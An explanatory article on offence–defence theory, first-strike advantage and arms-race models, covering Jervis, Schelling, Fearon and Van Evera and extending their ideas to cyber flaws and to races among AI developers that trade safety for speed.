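# Technologies that reward striking or deploying first, and the races they create

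## What it means for a technology to favour attack or to favour the first mover

Some weapons make it cheaper to attack than to defend, and some reward whichever side uses them first. Offence–defence theory is the branch of international relations that studies these two properties. Its main claim is that both push states towards arms races and war, even states that only want to keep what they have. Jervis (1978) set out most of the vocabulary in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, with armies, fleets and nuclear missiles in mind. Later writers have applied it to cyberattacks, drones and artificial intelligence.

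### Attack and defence as a ratio of costs

Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) express this offence–defence balance as a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion on a frontier and an attacker must spend $30 billion to break through, the balance is 3 and the defence has the advantage. If a new weapon lets the attacker through for $8 billion, the balance falls to 0.8 and the technology is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is cheaper than defending against the attack.

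Jervis reports that in the 1970s an anti-tank missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about $500,000, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that such missiles had restored the advantage of the defence. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a verdict. Comparing prices does not account for missiles that miss or crews that the attacker kills before they can fire.

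Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses the term more loosely. He thinks that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he calls a period offence-dominant when conquest is merely easier than usual. A fall in the ratio from 3 to 1.5 would qualify, though defence would still be cheaper. Besides weapons, he includes military doctrine, geography, social structure, and the alliances that would come to a victim's aid in the balance. Saying that a technology favours attack is therefore shorthand for saying that it lowers the attacker's costs relative to the defender's while these other factors stay the same.

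The ratio can also change as spending grows. In the simple models of ground invasion and cyberattack in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment favours the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high enough.

The cost ratio has its greatest effect on arms races. In an invented example, every weapon serves equally well for attack and defence, and the balance is 2, so a state can cancel each dollar its rival adds by spending 50 cents. If the rival adds $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and the race dies out after about $200 million in total. If the balance is 0.8, each dollar takes $1.25 to cancel, so the increases grow from $100 million to $125 million to $156 million and continue until a state runs out of money. The example follows Jervis's reasoning that where defence is cheaper, each response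 is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and states with moderate demands for safety can probably avoid a race.

### First-strike advantage

In a crisis, a government has to act with the forces it already owns, so the cost of weapons has little bearing on what it should do. Jervis treats as a separate question whether a state with a given inventory does better to attack or to absorb the other side's blow. First-strike advantage is the difference between a side's outcome if it strikes first and its outcome if its rival does. A country that would lose 20 cities if it struck first and 100 if its rival did has an advantage of 80 cities. If it would lose 100 either way, it has no advantage. Even a large advantage makes war attractive only to a government that expects an attack, since peace would spare all the cities. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled how each side's expectation of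 an attack can strengthen the other's.

When conquest takes relatively little force, striking first often brings a large advantage. Van Evera explains why with an example in which one state has half the forces of another and can reverse that ratio by a surprise attack. If conquest takes three times the defender's forces, neither state can conquer the other before or after the surprise attack. If it takes only one and a half times, the weaker state could be conquered before the attack but can conquer the other state after it.

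Nuclear missiles on submarines favour attack without favouring the first mover. No defence can stop them from destroying cities, and another missile costs far less than a defence that could stop it. Yet a country gains little by firing first, because the other side's submarines are hidden at sea and would survive to destroy the attacker's cities in return. Weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate, such as these, are called a second-strike force. An attack on the other side's weapons rather than its cities is called counterforce, and first-strike advantage between nuclear powers depends mainly on whether counterforce would work.

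| | Striking first gains much | Striking first gains little |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is cheaper than defence** | Nuclear bombers on open airfields, on both sides | Nuclear missiles on submarines that neither side can find |
| **Defence is cheaper than attack** | Strong border forts that take days to man, so that a surprise attacker finds them empty | The same forts with full garrisons; fleets in well-defended harbours |

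The empty forts are a made-up case. Van Evera's account implies that real ones should be uncommon, because an attacker facing strong defences can do little with an early lead. The bombers illustrate Jervis's point that a plane creates pressure for early use if it is easy to destroy on the ground, but not if it is easy to shoot down only after take-off.

Jervis treats secure nuclear forces, such as submarines, as equivalent to an advantage for the defence, because a state can protect its ability to retaliate for much less than its rival would have to spend to threaten it. In the 1970s the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Missile attack is cheap against cities but very expensive against submarines, so whether nuclear weapons favour attack depends on what the attacker is trying to destroy.

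### The security dilemma and Jervis's four situations

Many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The German scholar John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

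The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence–defence balance and partly on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When they can, a state that wants only safety can buy weapons that threaten no one, and its neighbours can recognise it as peaceful. States also get warning when another starts to buy offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban the weapons that make invasion possible.

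Delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, since the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. He was partly right. An anti-aircraft missile can only hit aircraft that come within its range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Jervis still thinks many cases are clear. A fort can shelter an attacking army but cannot occupy foreign soil, and most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an aggressor.

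A state can show that it does not plan a first strike more easily with missiles on submarines than with missiles on land. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or another missile in a first strike, so a rival watching a build-up cannot tell which use the owner intends. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use against other submarines. A state needs anti-submarine forces to threaten those, so it can show restraint by not building them. This signal is imperfect, because navies also hunt submarines that attack shipping, and a state must study anti-submarine warfare to know whether its own submarines are safe.

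Jervis combines the two variables into four situations, each with a nuclear version. One of them depends on MIRVs, several independently aimed warheads on one missile. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses more than one missile to destroy a single enemy missile in a hardened silo. With MIRVs, an attacker can destroy more missiles than it uses.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
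|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. Nuclear version: both sides rely on land-based missiles with MIRVs. | A security dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. Most periods of history. Nuclear version: well-protected land-based missiles without MIRVs. |
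| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and neighbours must watch for it. Nuclear version: submarines on both sides, and very effective means of hunting them. | Doubly stable. Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons. Nuclear version: submarines that neither side can find. |

The columns of this table combine the cost of attack with the advantage of striking first, two things Jervis regards as often linked. The nuclear entries cover attacks on weapons, not on cities. Jervis acknowledges that his scheme does not easily explain how the European powers avoided war in a series of crises before 1914.

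### Pre-emption, prevention and stability

A government launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes the other side will strike within hours or days. It launches a preventive attack when it expects the other side to grow stronger and fears that waiting would lead to a worse war years later, or leave it facing a rival too strong to resist. Bismarck called preventive war "suicide from fear of death", though he also held that no government convinced of a coming war would let the enemy choose the moment.

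Pre-emption and prevention also call for different remedies. Proof that a rival's forces are standing down removes the reason for pre-emption but not the reason for prevention, because, as Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own later selves. Van Evera argues that both motives grow stronger when attack is easy. Surprise brings a greater reward, and small changes in relative strength can decide who could conquer whom. A declining state therefore has more to fear from its decline and a better chance of stopping it by force.

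Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more or newer weapons. The same fear often undermines both, that an opponent could profit from a first strike, but a decision to pre-empt takes minutes to days while a build-up takes years. Two states with hidden submarines can have crisis stability and still spend heavily on quieter ones because each worries about what the other's research might find. A treaty that froze two fleets of bombers on open airfields would halt the build-up but leave the next crisis as dangerous as before.

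### Races and premature use

Rivals can compete at several stages of a technology's life. In a race to build, each tries to possess the technology first, sometimes believing that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In a race to deploy, the technology already works and each side hurries to put it into service. In a race to strike, both sides have it in service and each tries to use it against the other first.

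The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was about whether the country had to build it first. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got there first. Jervis draws a general lesson from such disputes, which is that a state can wait to see what its rival does only if it can safely come second.

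Races lead to premature use by pushing rivals to choose before they know enough. Premature use means attacking, deploying or automating earlier than the user would if no rival existed. An early attack is a pre-emptive strike made when nobody else was in fact about to strike. Early deployment puts a system into service before its makers have finished testing it. Early automation gives a decision to a machine because people would take too long to make it. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It comes close to early attack because a false alarm would make the launch unprovoked, and to early automation because having only a few minutes for judgement is an argument for leaving people out of the decision.

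Cyber operations add a different reason to act quickly. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Whoever holds one may lose it at any time, if the software's maker finds the flaw and issues an update, or patch, to fix it. The holder therefore has a reason to use it soon, even against an opponent who has no plans to attack.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Critics of offence–defence theory complain that scholars don't agree on how to define the balance and that nobody can measure it. The second complaint is more serious, because a weapon's effect depends on how each side uses it. German tanks led the attack that broke through the Ardennes in 1940, but a concentrated French armoured reserve could have cut them off and turned the breakthrough into a German disaster. Jervis, who cites the case, concedes that there is no simple way to tell which side a period's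 weapons favour.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that the critics exaggerate how hard the balance is to measure. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda attempt a measurement by applying four of Glaser and Kaufmann's indicators (cost, territorial goals, optimality and the way forces are employed) to drones in the defence of Taiwan. They conclude that drones can raise an attacker's losses and complicate its supply, provided that Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. This estimate is useful, but it would not transfer to another country that bought the same drones, because it is about one army and its plans.

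Van Evera also replies that leaders act on what they believe the balance between offence and defence to be. He holds that offence dominance is more often imagined than real, and that believing in it has larger effects than the reality does. In 1914 the European powers expected quick victories and rushed to attack, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

This saves the theory, but beliefs now explain much of what technology was supposed to explain. A historian who infers the belief from the decision to attack cannot then use it to explain that decision. The evidence for the belief has to come from war plans, budgets and memoranda written before the decision. It is also uncertain whether a belief that conquest is easy should make governments more or less willing to attack. Van Evera reports an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that easy conquest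 ought to make governments more careful, because a lost war then risks total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned this way.

Leaders can also fail to see a real advantage. In the 1950s nuclear bombers and missiles were vulnerable, and each side had more to gain from a first strike than its leaders realised. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if they had understood this.

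## Models of the decision to strike first

A government that fears an attack can err by striking a rival that was not going to attack, or by waiting and suffering an attack it might have prevented. How certain it should be before it strikes depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### The threshold for striking

Let *a* be a government's loss if it strikes a rival that was not about to attack, *b* its loss if it waits and the rival attacks, and *s* its loss if both strike at once. Peace costs nothing. If the government believes that the rival will attack with probability *p*, striking has an expected cost of *ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pb*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

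*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *s*).

Here *a* is the cost of wrongly attacking and *b* − *s* is the cost of wrongly holding back. If, for illustration, *a* is 20 cities, *s* is 60 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 20/(20 + 40), or one third. A government that thinks peace twice as likely as an attack is then at the threshold for striking, although it would much prefer peace. If both sides have well-protected forces, so that *a* is 90, *s* is 95 and *b* is 100, the threshold rises to 90/(90 + 5), or about 95 percent.

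First-strike advantage, *b* − *a*, falls from 80 cities to 10 between these cases, but it does not alone determine the threshold. If *a* is 20, *b* is 100 and *s* is 95, the advantage is still 80 cities, but the threshold is 80 percent. Such a government gains much by catching its rival unprepared but very little by firing when the rival is already firing.

The formula takes *p* as given. In a real crisis the rival makes the same calculation, so the chance that it will attack depends partly on what it expects the government to do.

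### Whether fear multiplies

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small fears could reinforce each other until two rational players attacked, even though both preferred peace. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may suspect that the other is about to shoot in self-defence and so have a reason to shoot first.

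Schelling (1960) reprinted the paper, with its models, in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He first listed the probability that the burglar wants to shoot, the probability that the burglar thinks the householder wants to, and so on. He gave this up because nothing linked one probability to the next, so a player would have to guess each separately.

He then built a game in which peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war, and both players know both chances. If each chance is 20 percent, a player gets 0.64 on average by choosing to hold back and 0.40 by attacking, so both hold back. If each is 80 percent, holding back yields 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. The better choice changes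 from holding back to attacking when the chances pass 50 percent. The threshold formula also gives 50 percent when losses are measured from the value of peace, with *a* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *b* = 1.5.

In this game, mutual fear either leaves the risk of attack at its original level or raises it to certainty. It never raises a 20 percent risk to 30 percent, for example. When neither player's original risk is high enough to justify a strike, each can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so neither attacks out of fear. But a high risk from one player is enough to make both attack. If one has an 80 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the other has a 20 percent chance, the safer player attacks to protect itself, and the other, foreseeing this, attacks too. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the players moved in turn.

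*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identifies four general conditions under which such games are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage.

Schelling also found that the ability to surprise an enemy can hurt the side that has it. Suppose one player's chance of irrational attack is 60 percent and the other's is 20 percent. The steadier player gets 0.12 by holding back and 0.20 by attacking, so it plans to attack. Its rival sees this and attacks as well, and both end up with 0. If the steadier player could not surprise its rival, it would get 0 by attacking and 0.08 by holding back, and both would hold back. A country may therefore benefit from improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where one should buy the other's padlock if the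 other cannot afford it.

Fear multiplies when people react out of nervousness. A householder's nervousness frightens a burglar, whose fright makes the householder more nervous, and the chance of a shot rises each time. Schelling noticed that a group can behave the same way even if every member is calm. If council members have different thresholds for attacking, more of them vote to attack as an enemy attack becomes more likely. When chance also affects the vote, for instance through absences, the probability of a majority for war rises gradually with that likelihood.

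### The trade-off in warning systems

With a warning system, the multiplier reappeared even for a single rational decision-maker. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. With a fixed budget, operators can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If they demand less evidence before retaliating, they miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms.

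An invented example shows how the same alarm can justify different decisions. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days without one. In calm times, when the chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a crisis, when the daily chance is 1 in 100, an alarm has a 50 percent chance of being real. A government with the vulnerable forces described earlier would fire on the crisis alarm because its threshold is one third, while one with the protected forces would wait because its threshold is about 95 percent.

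A government that grows more afraid has reason to set its system to react on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival now faces more danger and has reason to do the same. If each side answers a one-point rise in the other's risk of mistaken attack with a half-point rise in its own, the increases die out, but if each answers with more than a point, they keep growing. Schelling's model is stable when the two responses, multiplied together, come to less than one. He allowed that a government may instead become more cautious, because a rival on higher alert is harder to surprise and a mistaken attack on it would leave the attacker worse off.

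In Schelling's model, two sides with identical warning systems and equal chances of deliberate attack would do best to agree to have no warning systems, provided that a successful surprise attack was worth less to them than peace. This result depends on his assumption that the value of simultaneous war to each side is exactly the average of the values of striking first and being struck first. If warning made simultaneous war less bad than that average, for instance by giving people time to reach shelters, some warning would be worth keeping.

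Such a bargain would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors who can count radars cannot see how much evidence officers will demand in an emergency. Schelling therefore favoured visible changes, such as forces unsuited to surprise attack, or better warning equipment for both sides, paid for by the richer country. Better equipment can still do harm, because it may give each side a reason to choose a setting that produces more false alarms.

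### Bargaining under a first-strike advantage

Schelling's players can only attack or hold back, but governments can also negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments would ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them.

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and war costs them *c*A and *c*B. A prefers any share above *p* − *c*A to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *c*B. With even odds and costs of 0.15 each, any deal that gives A between 35 and 65 percent is better than war for both. Fearon shows that such a range always exists if there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes to gamble and the two can divide the stakes.

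A first-strike advantage raises what each side can get by breaking a bargain. Let A's chance of winning be *p*f if it attacks first and *p*s if B does, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of war. A will keep a bargain only if its share is above *p*f − *c*A, and B will keep it only if A's share is below *p*s + *c*B. No share satisfies both when *p*f − *p*s is greater than *c*A + *c*B, that is, when attacking first instead of being attacked first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war. The table uses illustrative numbers.

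| A's chance of winning if it strikes first / if B does | Cost of war to each side | Shares for A that both sides would keep to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.15 | 35 to 65 percent |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.15 | 45 to 55 percent |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.15 | None: A wants more than 55 percent, and B will concede less than 45 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.30 | 40 to 60 percent |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.30 | 20 to 80 percent |

Even an advantage too small to cause war by itself narrows the range of possible compromises, by two thirds in the second row. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so the same weapons could leave plenty of room for a deal over a minor island but none over a capital city.

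When the range disappears, both sides may still prefer a deal to war. In the third row, an even split gives each side 0.50, while a war in which both attacked at once with even odds would give each 0.35. But either side could get 0.55 by attacking by surprise, and no authority exists to punish it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not help, because the victim may not be alive to retaliate.

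Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often close the bargaining range completely. In July 1914 European leaders believed that striking first mattered a great deal, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other causes of war more dangerous. When the range is narrow, a bluff or a mobilisation meant as a signal can more easily push the two sides out of it.

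These results apply only where attacking first improves a state's chance of winning. If attackers merely suffer lower costs than defenders, the bargaining range narrows, but neither side's promise to keep the peace breaks down in this way. If a technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, the range may widen, in line with Fearon's objection about easy conquest.

### A rival that is growing stronger

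In Fearon's model of preventive war, state B is stronger today, but state A will overtake it next year. A would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, but B has no way to hold A to that promise. The model does not assume any advantage from surprise.

In an invented case, B's chance of winning a war is 70 percent this year and 30 percent in every later year. War costs each side 15 percent of the total value of the disputed territory, and both sides value each year's income from it at nine tenths of the previous year's. If B fights now, it can expect 70 − 15 = 55 percent of the total value. If it waits, A will be able to demand 85 percent from next year onward, because B could then expect only 30 − 15 = 15 percent from fighting. The most A can offer this year as compensation is all of the year's income, which is worth 10 percent of the total. With that and 15 percent of the remaining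 90 percent, B would get 23.5 percent, so it does better to fight now.

A permanent arrangement that gave B 60 percent would be better for both than war, but A cannot commit to one because next year it will gain by demanding more. In Fearon's notation, B attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after its rise and δ is the weight each side gives to next year relative to this one. In the example, a rise in A's chance of winning from 30 percent to just over 35 percent is enough for B to attack. Such a small shift is enough because it is sudden and permanent, while A can compensate B for only one year.

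B may fight now because it would have to accept a worse peace once A is stronger, even if it does not expect A to invade. If B could commit itself to fight later rather than give in, it would keep its bargaining power and have no reason to fight now. A can also sometimes avoid war by giving up part of what makes it stronger. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory let others gain some too.

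Powell (2006) finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, causes both preventive and pre-emptive war. The shift comes from economic or military growth in a preventive war and from the enemy's first blow in a pre-emptive one. The two motives can also add up. If the government in the threshold example expected to concede the equivalent of 10 cities later under peace, wrongly attacking would leave it only 10 cities worse off than peace, instead of 20. Its threshold would fall from one third to 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent.

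The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence. It warns of pre-emptive war, though a war fought for this reason would be preventive.

### How far the assumptions hold

Schelling's basic game and Fearon's model both treat a country as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of war itself. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may gain from a war while the population suffers, and he considers such cases very important in practice, but he leaves them out. In his model, a leader with little to lose personally would have a small *c*, so a modest first-strike advantage could eliminate the range of possible bargains even if war would be ruinous for the country.

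The assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs and likelihood of attacking is harder to defend. Schelling's chain of suspicion stops only because each player can see how dangerous the other is. RAND analysts later estimated how badly each side would fare if it struck first or second and combined the estimates in an index of stability, but a government in a crisis has to guess how its rival sees those outcomes.

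Governments also have reasons to hide what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by proving its strength, but Fearon points out that explaining its plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A first-strike advantage can therefore keep governments from sharing information that might have produced a deal. *War Is in the Error Term* also objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, whether a particular dispute ends in war is close to random, and his model is poorly suited to predicting individual wars.

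In Fearon's model, states attack only on purpose. A deal within his bargaining range removes the reason for a deliberate attack, but it does nothing about false alarms, which real warning systems have produced. Schelling's warning model covers this danger, but it assumes that each side responds by a rule set in advance. In practice, officers may wait for more evidence if they doubt an alarm, or may respond without waiting if they are frightened.

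Neither model includes a moral objection to striking first. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) argues that nuclear peace cannot be explained without something like one. The mathematician John von Neumann saw the American–Soviet confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and concluded that the United States should attack immediately. Since neither country attacked in four decades, Field infers that their leaders were not the purely self-interested players the theory describes.

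That inference depends on von Neumann's payoffs. He assumed that a successful surprise attack was better than peace, which makes *a* negative and attack the best choice at any level of fear. Schelling assumed that peace was better, and in his game even selfish players hold back when the risk of attack is low. The years before 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, are better evidence for Field's argument, because an American attack could not have brought nuclear retaliation. Field reports that Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war or a pre-emptive strike, but that neither was willing to approve an unprovoked surprise attack. The threshold formula can represent this reluctance as a greater loss from wrongly attacking. If moral objections raised *a* from 20 to 60 in the first example, the threshold would rise from about 33 percent to 60 percent.

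## Models of races to build and deploy

The first-strike models take each side's weapons as given, but a government that fears an attack can also build more weapons. Early models of arms races left out part of that choice. In Lewis Richardson's 1919 equations, states build automatically in response to each other. In later repeated prisoner's dilemmas, states choose whether to arm, but their weapons never accumulate and cannot be used to attack.

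### Building up to a stable level

In Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many units as the defender, so *m* represents the offence–defence balance. The winner takes over part of the loser's resources, and the loser gets nothing from then on. Surprise gives the attacker no extra advantage.

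If the states are patient and conquest is worth enough compared with the cost of arms, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. The number of units each then has is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

| Force ratio an attacker needs (*m*) | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
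| 1 | No limit |

When *m* is 2 and each state has one unit, a state that added a second while its rival did nothing would have a 2-to-1 advantage and could win. Once each has two, a third unit gives only a 3-to-2 advantage, so both can stop. A unit is whatever a state can add before its rival notices and responds. Better monitoring makes that amount smaller, so it lets both sides stop at a lower level, as stronger defences do.

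In a second version, where the larger force is only more likely to win, the states may fight at the start to avoid the cost of the build-up. Suppose a state's own resources are worth 100 to it over time, and conquering its rival would add 80 after the costs of war. An even chance of winning is worth half of 180, or 90. Both states then prefer immediate war if reaching the stable level would cost more than 10. A technology that favours attack makes immediate war more likely because it raises the stable level, which then costs more to reach.

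Equal states always keep equal forces in this model, but a gap between them would be dangerous. If *m* is 1.5 and one state has five units to the other's four, the stronger could win by building a sixth, and the weaker could prevent this by building a fifth. Each must guess what the other will build, and if the weaker state guesses wrong, the stronger attacks. Fearon finds that such a gap carries a greater risk of war early in a race than late. When one state wants only safety and the other wants territory, they must guess in this way from the start, though he thinks war would still not be very likely.

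### Whether easier conquest is always worse

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that an expensive peace can be worse for states than a quick war. They measure a state's welfare by the resources it expects to enjoy over time, before it knows whether it will win or lose. When defence is very strong, a few weapons deter attack and welfare is high. As attack becomes easier, states must spend more on deterrence and welfare falls, until deterrence fails and war is the only outcome.

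Beyond that point, welfare rises again as attacking becomes even easier. An extra weapon is most useful when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. When attackers have a large advantage, attacking matters more than having the bigger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end in fewer campaigns. Welfare is U-shaped, and it is lowest at an intermediate offensive advantage, where states pay for large forces and any war is long.

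Bressler and colleagues cite Japan's civil wars between about 1467 and 1600. Hundreds of small states fought for over a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and forms of military organisation then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country. In China, the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years, after two and a half centuries of war.

These examples suit the model because the victor had no serious rival left. In a system of many states, a winner may soon face another opponent. The model also assumes that decisive wars do less harm because they are short. A nuclear war could be over in hours and still destroy both countries, so the rising half of the curve gives little reassurance about nuclear war. Bressler and colleagues advise caution because leaders have often expected quick victories and got wars of attrition, as Germany did in the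 Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. They also consider a strong defence the best case and voluntary federation better than conquest.

### How the balance shifts as spending grows

Fearon's formula treats *m* as constant while forces grow. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growth can shift the balance, first toward the attacker and later toward the defender. In War on the Rocks, they explain this using software flaws. At first, more searching mainly helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. In the long run, defenders find every findable flaw, leaving attackers none to exploit.

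Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender who search equally hard each have the same chance of finding any given flaw. If that chance is 10 percent, the attacker will know of, on average, 9 flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 at 50 percent, then falls to 9 at 90 percent and about 1 at 99 percent.

An attacker may need only one flaw. Even when each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of knowing at least one that the defender does not. The defender therefore gains the advantage late, and may never gain it if each update adds new flaws or users are slow to install repairs.

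If armies follow the same pattern, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of ground invasion, two lightly armed neighbours who begin a build-up will at first make conquest easier. They may reach a safer balance if they keep building, but Fearon's formula, which holds *m* constant, does not capture the danger they face before then.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Developers of a new technology can also gain speed by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where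 *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A high µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, so the risk of disaster falls as µ rises. The risk also falls as enmity falls. The table applies the model's formulas with µ set at 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
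| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether it is behind, whereas a team that knows it is weak gives up safety to improve its chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster.

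The pattern has exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues the related result that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves spending towards speed.

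In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot make a deal or respond to what they learn, so the model leaves out the main ways information could help. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, list that study among work on promoting cooperation in a race.

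### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each player prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if the other races. An agreement has to punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it may be enough to convince each side that the other is complying.

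The same technology can produce either game. In a hypothetical example, two careful developers each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner's system has a 5 percent risk of disaster. If only one cuts its testing, it wins 70 percent of the time, but its system has a 20 percent risk of disaster. If both cut testing, each still wins half the time, and the winner's system has a 20 percent risk. Each developer values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. The table shows a developer's average payoff for two values it could place on a rival's safe win.

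| Value of a rival's safe win | Developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Careful | 0.475 | 0.285 |
| 0 | Cuts tests | 0.560 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | Careful | 0.713 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | Cuts tests | 0.703 | 0.600 |

If developers place no value on a rival's safe win, each does better by cutting tests whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.400 when they could have had 0.475. If they value a rival's safe win at 0.5, each does best by matching the other's choice. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a value of about 0.45, and above about 0.72 a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Even a developer that places no value on a rival's safe win would match a careful rival if cutting tests raised the risk of disaster above 32 percent.

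An assurance game can still end badly. At a value of 0.5, a developer gains 0.01 by matching a careful rival but loses 0.035 by being careful while the rival cuts corners. It should therefore be careful only if it is at least 78 percent sure that the rival will be. At a value of 0.6, it needs to be only 40 percent sure.

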